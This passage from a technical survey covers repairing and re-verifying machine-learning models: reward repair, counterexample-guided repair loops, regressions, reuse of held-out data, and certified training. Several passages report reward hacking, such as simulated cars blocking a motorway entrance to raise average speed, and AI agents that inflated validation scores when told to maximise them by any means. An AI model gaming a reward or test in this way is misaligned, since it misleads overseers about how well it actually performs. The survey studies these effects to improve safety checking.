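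reward = 0.38 × lane + 0.29 × distance from the nearest unsafe state + 1.21 × reaching the target

Under this reward, the best action in S1, directly behind the van, is to drive on and hit it. The repair looks for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies:

Q(S1, change lane) > Q(S1, drive on)

Q is the total reward the car can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Raising the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 is enough to make the car change lane in S1.

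This constraint compares two actions in one state and guarantees nothing about the other ten states. Because the weights apply in every state, changing one can alter the car's behaviour anywhere. In the published policies, the car also behaves differently in S8, in the left lane, where it now returns to the right lane instead of driving on. This side effect was harmless because the expert did the same, but the constraint would also have allowed a harmful one. Both published policies also change lane in the starting state, S0, so a car that starts there would apparently never reach S1. With 11 states, a person can read the whole policy and confirm that it avoids the unsafe ones. A larger system needs a model checker to test the full requirement, "never reach S2 or S10", on the repaired policy.

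Ghosh and colleagues also give a more general method. It lowers the probability of every path that breaks a rule, then estimates a reward from the new path probabilities. This covers whole paths instead of one decision. But a reward with only three weights may be unable to reproduce those probabilities, so the resulting policy still needs checking.

People often cannot write the missing rule but can recognise bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway entrance so that no one else could join. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction, g, from comparisons:

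repaired reward = original reward + g

In each round, a person compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the original reward ranked a pair correctly, the method keeps the correction g close to zero. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, and its final policies outperformed the reference policies.

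The policy is also guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, provided that the comparisons contain no errors, cover every relevant pair of runs and meet some further conditions. The experiments used simulated comparisons with random errors, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Even when the guarantee holds, the policy can be unsafe if the reference policy is unsafe. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so a policy that passes verification cannot be assumed to pass after further training.

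OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a repair of both the reward and the training data in a commercial product. Its models had started to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the reward for that personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The habit had also spread to answers without the setting, possibly because later training reused some of the model's own outputs. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in its coding tool, Codex. A developer who repairs a reward therefore also has to find the datasets and models that the old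 reward has affected.

### The records an assessor needs

A repaired dataset on its own does not show what the developer removed. In the sensor network, an assessor who saw only the final traces would find nearly perfect forwarding and no sign that 60% of the original attempts had failed. To review a data repair, the assessor needs:

- the original and repaired datasets, with a list of every record that the developer dropped, changed or added, and the old and new values
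- the reason for each change, or for each group of similar changes, and whether the records were wrong or described behaviour that the system should not copy
- the property, the operations that the repair could use, any protected records and the cap on deletions
- the trusted items, who verified them, and how many of the flagged records experts examined and found to be wrong
- the starting model, training code, settings and random seeds, with the results of every retraining run, including the failures
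- for large models, the result of removing or changing the same number of records at random

For a reward repair, the assessor also needs the old and new rewards, the constraint or comparisons behind the change, and a list of the states or test cases in which the policy now acts differently.

Repair can also depend on knowing where each training example came from. Xiao and Aranguri's most effective repair was to drop the answers of four models, which they could do only because the dataset identified the model that wrote each answer. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name the data source behind its own behaviour, which could help a developer decide where to look. Because that answer comes from the model under review, an assessor should use it as a lead and check it against records made when the developer collected the data.

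## Checking again after a repair

A proof or test result applies only to the exact model the developer checked, so earlier results no longer apply once a repair has changed the parameters. The failed property may still fail on inputs the repair did not cover, and a property that used to hold may now fail. The developer therefore has to check the repaired model, and often has to repair it again.

### The repair loop

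Counterexample-guided repair turns this into an algorithm. In the form that Boetius and colleagues study, it builds up a list of counterexamples by repeating three steps:

1. Search all the inputs in scope for the one that violates the property most. If there is no violation, stop, because the property holds.
2. Add that input to the list.
3. Find the lowest-cost parameters that give an acceptable output on every input in the list, and return to step 1.

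The quantity to minimize can be the training error or the distance from the original parameters. The property usually covers infinitely many inputs, but step 3 deals only with the few in the list, so it is much easier than solving the whole repair problem at once.

Take the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, with one number, a, that the repair may change:

y = a ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

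The output y is ax for x up to 0.5 and 0.5 − (1 − a)x for larger x. At first a = 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.4. The penalty for a repair is the size of the change in a.

| Round | a | Highest output | Counterexample | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, at every x from 0.5 to 1 | x = 1 | a − 0.5 ≤ 0.4, so a ≤ 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45, at x = 0.5 | x = 0.5 | 0.5a ≤ 0.4, so a ≤ 0.8 |
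| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4, at x = 0.5 | None | None |

The first repair corrected the output at x = 1. But with a = 0.9, the output still exceeds 0.4 at every x from 0.45 to just below 1. A developer who reran only the original counterexample would have seen it pass and released a model that breaks the limit over more than half of its input range.

As in the earlier repair of this network, the correct output at x = 0.4 also falls, from 0.4 to 0.32. Suppose the owner also needs y to stay within 0.05 of x for x from 0 to 0.4. The original network met this requirement exactly, but the repaired one violates it for every x above 0.25. The loop did not prevent this because nobody had included the requirement.

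Boetius and colleagues note that the algorithm can handle several properties if the developer adds conditions for each one and verifies each separately. Here the second property requires a ≥ 0.875, which contradicts a ≤ 0.8. A loop that dealt with one property at a time and forgot the other would switch between these two values forever. A loop that keeps both conditions finds that no value of a works, and the developer can then allow a different change. Moving the second ReLU's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 gives:

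y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.4)

This equals x up to 0.4 and stays at 0.4 from there on. It satisfies both properties and changes only the outputs that broke the limit.

### Whether the loop ends

If the loop ends and the verifier is sound, the property holds. Boetius and colleagues also proved that the repair is then optimal, at least among similar parameter values. But each repair could lead to a new counterexample, so the loop might never end. For some kinds of model, they settled whether the loop must end, but they left the question open for the most important kind.

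| Model and inputs | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear models, such as linear regression, with linear properties | Yes |
| A linear classifier or a single ReLU neuron, with a fixed range for each input | Yes |
| A neural network with a bounded set of inputs | Unknown |
| A neural network with an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any of these, if the verifier may return any violation instead of the worst one | No |

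A linear model always has its worst violation at a corner of the input range. There are finitely many corners, so the list eventually contains every corner that matters. A neural network can have its worst violation anywhere in the range, and the location can move when the weights change. For the two-ReLU network, it is at x = 0.5. Most practical properties, including those for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, belong in the "unknown" row.

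The last row of the table matters because most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. In the two-ReLU example, such a verifier might return x = 0.45, then 0.475, then 0.4875, which lead to a = 0.889, 0.842 and 0.821. If each counterexample is half as far from 0.5 as the one before, a approaches 0.8 without reaching it, and every check fails. Boetius and colleagues give a worse example, in which the parameter has to reach 1 but an unlucky sequence of counterexamples never takes it past 1/2.

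A margin solves the problem in the two-ReLU example. If each repair uses a limit of 0.39 while the check keeps the limit of 0.4, the same three counterexamples lead to a = 0.8, which passes. Margins also help with larger networks if the weights stay within fixed limits. When the output at one input is 0.01 inside the limit, any input that violates the limit must be at least some minimum distance away. Each new counterexample must lie at least that far from all the earlier ones, so a bounded input range has room for only finitely many. That number can still be enormous, and step 3 has to find a solution every time.

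In practice, stopping at the first violation does little harm. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first violation with verifiers that find the worst one, using a digit classifier, the ACAS Xu networks and two sets of smaller networks. On the digit classifier and ACAS Xu, repairing with the worst violation took fewer rounds more often than repairing with the first, but finding it took so long that stopping at the first was faster in most cases. A falsifier saved more time, finding counterexamples on the digit classifier about ten times faster than the verifier. A developer can therefore repair the model until the falsifier finds no more counterexamples, then run the verifier, which often leads to a few more rounds of repair.

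Some models can be repaired without the loop. For linear regression with one input, checking the two ends of the input range is enough, so an optimiser can solve the whole repair problem directly. Boetius and colleagues applied this method to 100 small models used in database indexes. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification afterwards, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so no repair existed for the other 28%, whereas a loop-based tool can fail even when a repair exists.

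Later work has extended the guarantee to one kind of controller. For controllers that choose a sequence of actions, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that the loop produces a safe controller if it ends, but may not end. Kresse and colleagues proved in 2026 that their method, ReachECO, always ends when the controller has finitely many cells, the repair chooses from finitely many actions and the check covers a fixed number of steps, although it may end by reporting "unknown". The proof also assumes that the solver finds a repair satisfying all the accumulated conditions whenever one exists. ReachECO makes lasting progress because it records the states from which it has shown that no permitted action can avoid danger, and it never drops a condition it has traced back to the starting states. Whether the loop always ends for ordinary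 neural networks with bounded inputs remains an open question.

Kresse and colleagues also report that one of their car controllers had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the repaired controller passed verification. The simulations had almost never visited some of these cells, which could represent rare dangers or false alarms caused by loose bounds. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

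Repairs that pass the same check can also change a controller by very different amounts. On a cruise-control task, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while a loop that fine-tuned the same type of controller changed about 97%. Both repaired controllers passed, but almost no earlier test result would still apply after the fine-tuning.

### What repairs break elsewhere

A regression is a case that the model got right before the repair and gets wrong after it. Overall accuracy can hide regressions because each one cancels out a corrected error.

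*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, is the broadest comparison. It covers 16 repair methods on five image datasets, with one network for each dataset. The networks range from an eight-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer ImageNet classifier. The table gives the averages for three groups of methods.

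| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Share of errors corrected | Regressions, as a share of all test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data or the training of the whole model (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Particular neurons (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The last two columns are percentages of different totals, one of the model's errors and the other of all cases. A model with 90% accuracy has nine correct answers for every error, so correcting 15% of its errors adds only 1.5 points, and regressions on 1.94% of all cases would more than cancel this. One method, Editable Training, left accuracy at about 65.5% on a dataset with 10,000 test images. It had corrected about 36% of the errors, or some 1,250 images, but introduced errors on about 1,240 others, so a developer who looked only at accuracy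 would have seen almost no change.

The averages also make the methods that retrain the whole model look better than they are, because they leave out five cases in which these methods cut accuracy by more than 10%. Those five are among the 17 combinations of method and dataset, out of 80, that produced no usable result. The figures for layers come from only two methods, neither of which worked on every dataset.

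Only 11 of the 63 usable results corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and 10 of these came from the first group. Methods that made larger changes tended to correct more errors but also cause more regressions. GenMuNN, which changes neurons by trial and error, caused almost no regressions but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

Repairs also affected properties that accuracy doesn't measure:

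- **Robustness.** HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, raised accuracy by about 5% on one dataset but made models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. Editable Training never reduced robustness where it produced a usable model.
- **Fairness.** On a dataset of faces, 3M-DNN, which repairs layers, worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%. INNER, which repairs neurons, improved it by 34%.

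No method was best on every measure. Results on small models also did not reliably predict results on larger ones. Apricot, which adjusts weights using 20 separately trained models, corrected more than 70% of the digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% of the errors of a 69-layer network. It was also one of the five methods that failed on ImageNet.

You et al. also found that some earlier researchers had repaired models using part of the test set, or had used the test set to choose the best repaired model. A good score on those images is weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones. You et al. used separate sets of images to repair the models, choose among the repaired versions and measure the final result.

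A developer can reduce the side effects of a repair by combining the repaired model's predictions with those of the original. In the example that You and colleagues analyse, this reduced regressions and improved fairness and robustness while keeping accuracy fairly high. The combination is a new model, so the developer has to check it too.

### Repair without regressions

Some customers want a repair that breaks nothing. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at Fujitsu to repair a car-image classifier in this way. They distinguish a weaker requirement, that overall accuracy does not fall, from a stricter one, that every image in the target group that was classified correctly before the repair is still classified correctly after it.

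The team tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent individual regressions. For images showing the front or back of a car, they met both requirements, but accuracy improved only slightly. When they allowed no regressions on the training or test images, the repair typically corrected at most one error. Some settings barely changed the weights.

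When Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of correctly classified images that the search had to preserve from 500 to 1,000, regressions increased. The search used a score based on the share of images preserved, so breaking one image lowered the score by half as much as before. An alternative setting gives a repair a score of zero if it breaks any of the protected images, but it does not protect images outside that sample. They conclude that preventing regressions on unseen data is inherently difficult.

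They also searched for good settings by hand and reported the ones with the fewest regressions on the test images. With 66 combinations to choose from, the best may have done well partly by chance.

### Reusing held-out cases

When the check is a test, every repair round uses the held-out data again. How much this matters depends on how the developer chooses what to test. If they fix a list of k models before seeing any results, the following formula limits the error in every model's measured accuracy at once:

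error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of held-out cases and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.014 for one model and 0.023 for 1,000 models. Testing that many models instead of one therefore adds less than a percentage point of uncertainty.

In a repair loop, however, each result influences the next repair. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the error then grows, in the worst case, roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test cases. For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, this is about 0.3, ignoring a constant factor.

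A simple attack shows where the error comes from. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set gets about 50% of the held-out cases right, but some score 50.4% and others 49.6% by luck. The attacker reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote among all 1,000. The vote gets about 60% of the held-out cases right, but it does no better than a coin toss on new ones. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the held-out score also accumulates lucky results, though usually unintentionally and much less efficiently.

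It can happen with an ordinary method too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random data with 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the answer. They selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the answer in both the training and the held-out data, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%.

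Their remedy is a reusable holdout, which lets the developer use the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model, Thresholdout compares accuracy on the training data with accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

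The guarantee allows a very large number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting, but it requires a lot of data. By the paper's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 1.7 million held-out cases, even when the budget allows only one question to reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

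### How much harm reuse does in practice

Reuse has often done much less damage than the worst case suggests. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

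The newest models came after the most tuning on the old images, yet they tended to lose the least accuracy. This suggests that reuse did not cause the drops. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder new images. The drops still matter for a repaired model, because a held-out score can be accurate for one collection of images and more than ten points too high for the next.

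Researchers have suggested several reasons for the limited harm. Feldman and colleagues found that overfitting is harder when there are many classes, because a random guess is rarely right. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained only about 3 points after 5,000 queries. A filter that either allows or blocks a request has only two classes, so it gets little of this protection. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another reason, which is that the models researchers test are similar to each other.

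A newer explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets while repeatedly checking them on the same validation data. Another agent, which never saw those data, could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description. A description that short can't include many accidental details of the validation cases. Telling the agents only whether each model beat the previous best worked as well as giving them full scores.

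The results were different when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. An outsider should therefore ask what the developer could see and what incentives they had, as well as how often they ran the test.

Other recent results also depend on the setup. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting in automatic searches for model settings, but kept a separate test set as a precaution. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a tool called GEPA improved an AI agent on the tasks used for tuning, but its changes helped little on new tasks or made performance worse.

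Some apparent overfitting may be measurement error. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that enter data-science competitions, where earlier agents had seemed to overfit during long searches. The new system used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% to choose the final one. It hid the labels in both smaller sets from the agents. Performance then kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, and the researchers attribute the earlier declines to noise in the evaluation, from sources such as software bugs and lucky data splits.

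A repair pipeline can use a similar arrangement with two sets of cases. The checker uses one set to find failures, which it returns to the developer. It uses a held-out set to judge the repaired model, and the developer never sees which of those cases failed. If the checker returns failed cases from the held-out set, they become repair data and the checker must replace them.

The formula for models fixed in advance, which Bertran and colleagues also use for their agents, shows how much this restriction helps. Suppose the pipeline allows 20 repair attempts, reports only "pass" or "fail" on 10,000 held-out cases and stops at the first pass. The developer can learn only how many attempts have failed from the held-out data, so at most 20 different models can ever reach the test, and the error limit is 0.018. To show an accuracy of at least 95%, the checker would set the pass mark at 96.8%. If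 testing continued after a pass, there would be about a million possible sequences of answers, and the limit would rise to 0.030.

### Repeated attempts at a proof

Repeated checking does not make a sound proof less valid. If a verifier proves the property on the 1,000th repair, the 999 earlier failures don't weaken the result, because the proof covers every input in scope and there is no sample to overfit. The developer can also see every counterexample and use it in the next repair.

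Rechecking a repaired model is reliable only if the verifier is sound. A repair loop stops at the first "holds" verdict, whether or not it is correct, so each additional attempt increases the chance that a verifier bug lets an unsafe model through. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes one unsafe model in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the loop submits 100 unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. Using a separate program to check a proof certificate would catch most such errors.

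The property also has to stay the same, since a developer who relaxes it after each failure will end up with a valid proof of a weaker requirement.

### What to recheck

After each repair, the developer should run the quick checks first and drop the model if it fails one. Before release, the final model needs all of the following:

- **All properties.** Verify every property again, including those that held before the repair, on the exact parameters for deployment. Run all earlier counterexamples on the deployed program too.
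- **Held-out cases.** Use cases that played no part in training, repair or the choice between repaired models. Record how many times the developer has tested against them and what each test revealed.
- **Regressions.** Compare the old and new models case by case, and list every case that went from right to wrong. Judge these by the harm they could cause as well as by their number. Measure robustness and differences between groups separately.
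- **Stopping rule.** Before the first repair, set the maximum number of rounds, the time limit, the safety margin and the number of regressions that would rule out release. Decide what happens if the loop reaches a limit without a pass, such as keeping the old model with restrictions on its use. Record every attempt, including the failures.

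## Building the check into training instead

A separate check has to work with whatever network training produces. If the network wasn't trained to be easy to verify, it may satisfy the property but take too long to verify, because its ReLUs can switch on and off in too many combinations. The pipeline then stalls, because an undecided result doesn't justify release and gives the repair component no counterexample to work on.

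*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) measured the problem on two image classifiers with the same architecture. The first was trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to raise the network's error. The second also used a verifier's bounds during training. The test allowed every pixel of a photograph to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Under strong attacks, the first network still classified 73% of the test images correctly, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could prove this for only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The second network classified 71% correctly under attack, and the verifier could prove this for 64.4%.

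*Trainify*, a framework that verifies a controller within its training loop, is based partly on the argument that finding faults after training takes more time and money. How much more depends on the repair, because a local patch such as REASSURE's takes seconds, whereas repairing a large model's data means training it again.

### Training on a verifier's bounds

Certified training makes the verifier's bounds part of the quantity that training minimises. For each training example, it works as follows:

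1. Take the region of inputs around the example where the property should hold.
2. Carry this region through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on each output.
3. Find the worst outcome the bounds allow. For a classifier, this is the smallest lead that the right class could have over each of the others.
4. Calculate the error for that outcome and adjust the weights to reduce it, often together with the error on the original example.

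The method uses bounds because finding the true worst case at every training step would take far too long. The error in step 4 is never smaller than the true worst-case error, so reducing it far enough guarantees good behaviour throughout the region.

The two-ReLU network shows the side effect. Its output never exceeds 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 1. For the property y ≤ 0.6, the bound is 0.4 too high, so certified training penalises a network that already satisfies the property. Suppose training can change two weights, a and b, which start at 1:

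y = a ReLU(x) − b ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

If b isn't negative, the interval bound is a, because interval arithmetic allows the first ReLU to be 1 while the second is 0. Training therefore has to lower a to 0.6. With a = 0.6, the average squared error relative to the original output is smallest when b = 0, which gives y = 0.6x.

The interval bound is now exact, and the simplest verifier can prove the property. But training has made the network less accurate in order to tighten its bounds. The output at x = 0.5 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the output at x = 1 has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, and the second ReLU no longer does anything.

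Larger networks show a similar effect. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated how many neurons switch on or off within the permitted range of changes. On handwritten digits, interval training left about a third as many of these neurons as a leading form of adversarial training. A verifier then has fewer cases to split, which makes verification much faster.

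Tighter bounds might seem the obvious way to avoid the loss of accuracy, but training on them has usually produced worse networks. Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, yet they give a smoother training objective. The best recent methods keep the intervals and weaken the penalty. One of them, MTL-IBP, mixes two kinds of error:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the worst input an attack finds + α × error from the interval bounds

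In the two-ReLU example, an attack finds no violation of y ≤ 0.6. If the error is the excess over the limit, setting α = 0.1 reduces the penalty from 0.4 to 0.04. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input that the attack found. A low loss under either method doesn't prove that the network meets the limit, because the attack may have missed a worse input, so a verifier must still check the network after training.

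### Training with logical constraints

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, turn a written requirement into a penalty that is zero exactly when the requirement is met. The main rules are:

| Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| t ≤ u | max(t − u, 0) |
| A and B | penalty for A + penalty for B |
| A or B | penalty for A × penalty for B |

One of their constraints applies to a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, including "baby", "boy" and "woman". It requires the total probability that the network gives to classes of people to be either very low or very high. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95, a total of 0.3 gets a penalty of (0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.1625. The penalty is zero at 0.05 or below and at 0.95 or above.

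When a requirement covers every input in a region, DL2 searches the region for a counterexample and trains the network to reduce the penalty at that input. It penalises only the violations it finds, so it would add no penalty for the two-ReLU network under the requirement y ≤ 0.6. For the same reason, a penalty of zero doesn't prove that the requirement holds.

The effect on accuracy varies with the constraint. When only a fifth of the training images had labels, applying the class-group constraint to unlabelled images raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and the share of test images that met the constraint from 74.8% to 90.9%. On pictures of clothing, a limit on how fast the output could change raised the share that met the constraint from 0% to 98.6% but lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 81.1%. Constraints that needed a search made each pass through the data roughly ten times slower.

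These shares depend on how hard the tester looks for violations. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) used DL2 to train a digit classifier whose output probabilities should change by at most 0.1 when the pixels change by up to 0.4 of their range. The classifier met the requirement for 99.4% of images when the changes were random, but for only 80.8% when a search chose changes to violate it. Its accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained the ordinary way.

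A network can also meet an "if" requirement by avoiding the situations it covers. Another of their constraints had two parts, one for when the network strongly favoured even digits and one for when it strongly favoured odd digits. After training with one of the logics they tested, each part's condition was false for about 95% of images, compared with 63% and 56% after ordinary training, so the network mostly met the constraint through avoidance. A verifier would accept this, so a developer should also count how often the condition is true.

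### Splitting the input range during training

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines certified training with the splitting that verifiers use. It divides the input range into pieces and computes bounds on the network's output for each one. The penalty for a piece is the distance between the worst output its bounds allow and the nearest acceptable output. In each round, ART adjusts the weights to reduce the penalties and splits the pieces with the largest ones. If every penalty reaches zero, the bounds prove the property for the whole range.

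Splitting can avoid the damage that interval training did to the two-ReLU network. Interval bounds prove y ≤ 0.6 for the original weights once the pieces are small enough, as in the section on checking, so training doesn't need to change those weights. In its experiments, ART could create up to 5,000 pieces before it first changed a weight.

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which violated at least one safety property. ART produced a provably safe version of all 36, taking about 70 seconds each on average. Without splitting, the same method succeeded on 34. The original training data is not public, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on random inputs. Agreement averaged 96.1%, but some disagreement is desirable when the original was unsafe. The nine networks that were already safe needed no repair, so they show more clearly how much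 accuracy ART loses. Agreement there averaged 96.3%, which means the advice changed on almost 4% of inputs.

ART doesn't always prove every property. On the task of predicting whether two vehicles will collide, it proved 481 of 500 properties and reached 96.8% accuracy. An earlier network reached 99.9% accuracy but satisfied only 328 of the properties.

Lin and colleagues also tried retraining eight of the aircraft networks on counterexamples. This failed in most cases and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. The result is evidence against retraining on individual counterexamples, but not against repair after training in general, since direct repair methods such as REASSURE have fixed faults in networks of this kind.

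### What verifiability costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer under every permitted change. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for good training settings more widely than earlier researchers had. The table compares their results with those of Mao and colleagues and De Palma. Each pair gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. De Palma's figures are for the main new method, and the others are for the listed network with the highest certified accuracy.

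| Images | Change allowed per pixel | Ordinary training | Mao and colleagues | De Palma | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 / 98.5 | | |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | | 98.5 / 94.0 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 91.3 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 91.3 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
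| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 48.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Training for verifiability lowers accuracy very little on digits. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel's range, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 36 to 40 points, and the proofs cover only about a third of the images. Certified accuracy at this setting is almost the same in all three studies. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled, because plain interval training does about as well as newer methods when properly tuned.

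Developers can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues trained one network that reached 42.1% ordinary and 27.4% certified accuracy, and another that reached 39.8% and 30.7%. Finding such networks took 300 training runs per method on each benchmark.

The results in the table are probably better than they would be on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost all worse. Some of that drop may come from setting aside a fifth of the training images.

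The table has no certified figure for ordinary training, but ordinarily trained networks usually fail robustness properties outright. Flinkow and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained digit classifier and found violations for all but 0.02% of the images. A check after training can handle this case quickly, because one counterexample is enough to show that the property fails. Adversarial training removes most of the easily found counterexamples but doesn't make the network provably robust, so more checks end undecided.

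Mao and colleagues report roughly zero certified accuracy after adversarial training on every benchmark, but they tested only ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma found similar results on larger samples, except on TinyImageNet, where the verifier certified 17.4% of images for the adversarially trained network and 32.6% for the one trained with bounds.

### The case for a separate check

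Advocates of a separate check like being able to change the property without changing the trainer. The standard tools support this. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the network and the property are in separate files, and the property file contains no reference to a particular network. If an engineer adds a requirement after an accident, a verifier can test every existing network against it the same day.

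Certified training requires the property to be specified in advance, and gains on one property may not carry over to another. In tests by Mao and colleagues, digit classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes also handled many kinds of image corruption better than ordinary classifiers did, but they were no better at handling changes in brightness.

A separate check also works on other people's models. A buyer or regulator usually cannot retrain a supplier's network but can run a verifier on it if the supplier hands over the weights. This may partly explain why the approach is popular. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning were for networks that had already been trained.

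The third argument is that the final verdict doesn't depend on the training code, which is often complicated and sometimes wrong. Mao and colleagues found that several published implementations of certified training had errors affecting batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages over a group of examples. Most researchers would have missed these errors, because finding them required a careful reading of the code. A separate verifier judged the finished networks, so the errors could make a network less accurate or harder to verify, but they couldn't cause the verifier to prove a false property.

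### Training with one method and checking with another

A developer can use both designs together. All three studies in the table trained networks with interval bounds and then checked the finished networks with a separate branch-and-bound verifier. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, De Palma used OVAL, and Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN.

The separate verifier also allows better training. If the training bounds had to supply the proof, the interval bound for the two-ReLU network would have to fall to 0.6. A verifier that splits the range can prove the property while the interval bound is still 1, so training can use a much weaker penalty. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, Mao and colleagues got 67.5% ordinary and 56.0% certified accuracy from pure interval training. MTL-IBP, which uses a weaker penalty, reached 78.8% and 64.4% with the same verifier. At 8/255 the advantage was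 smaller, about six points of ordinary accuracy and almost no certified accuracy.

The developer has to make sure that the property in the training code matches the one in the verifier's file. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the two can differ even for simple robustness. For example, the training code might require that no output probability change by more than 0.1. If the two leading classes start at 0.45 and 0.40, a change of 0.05 in each can reverse them, so a network trained to meet this requirement could still fail a check that its answer never changes. Generating both versions from one specification would prevent the mismatch.

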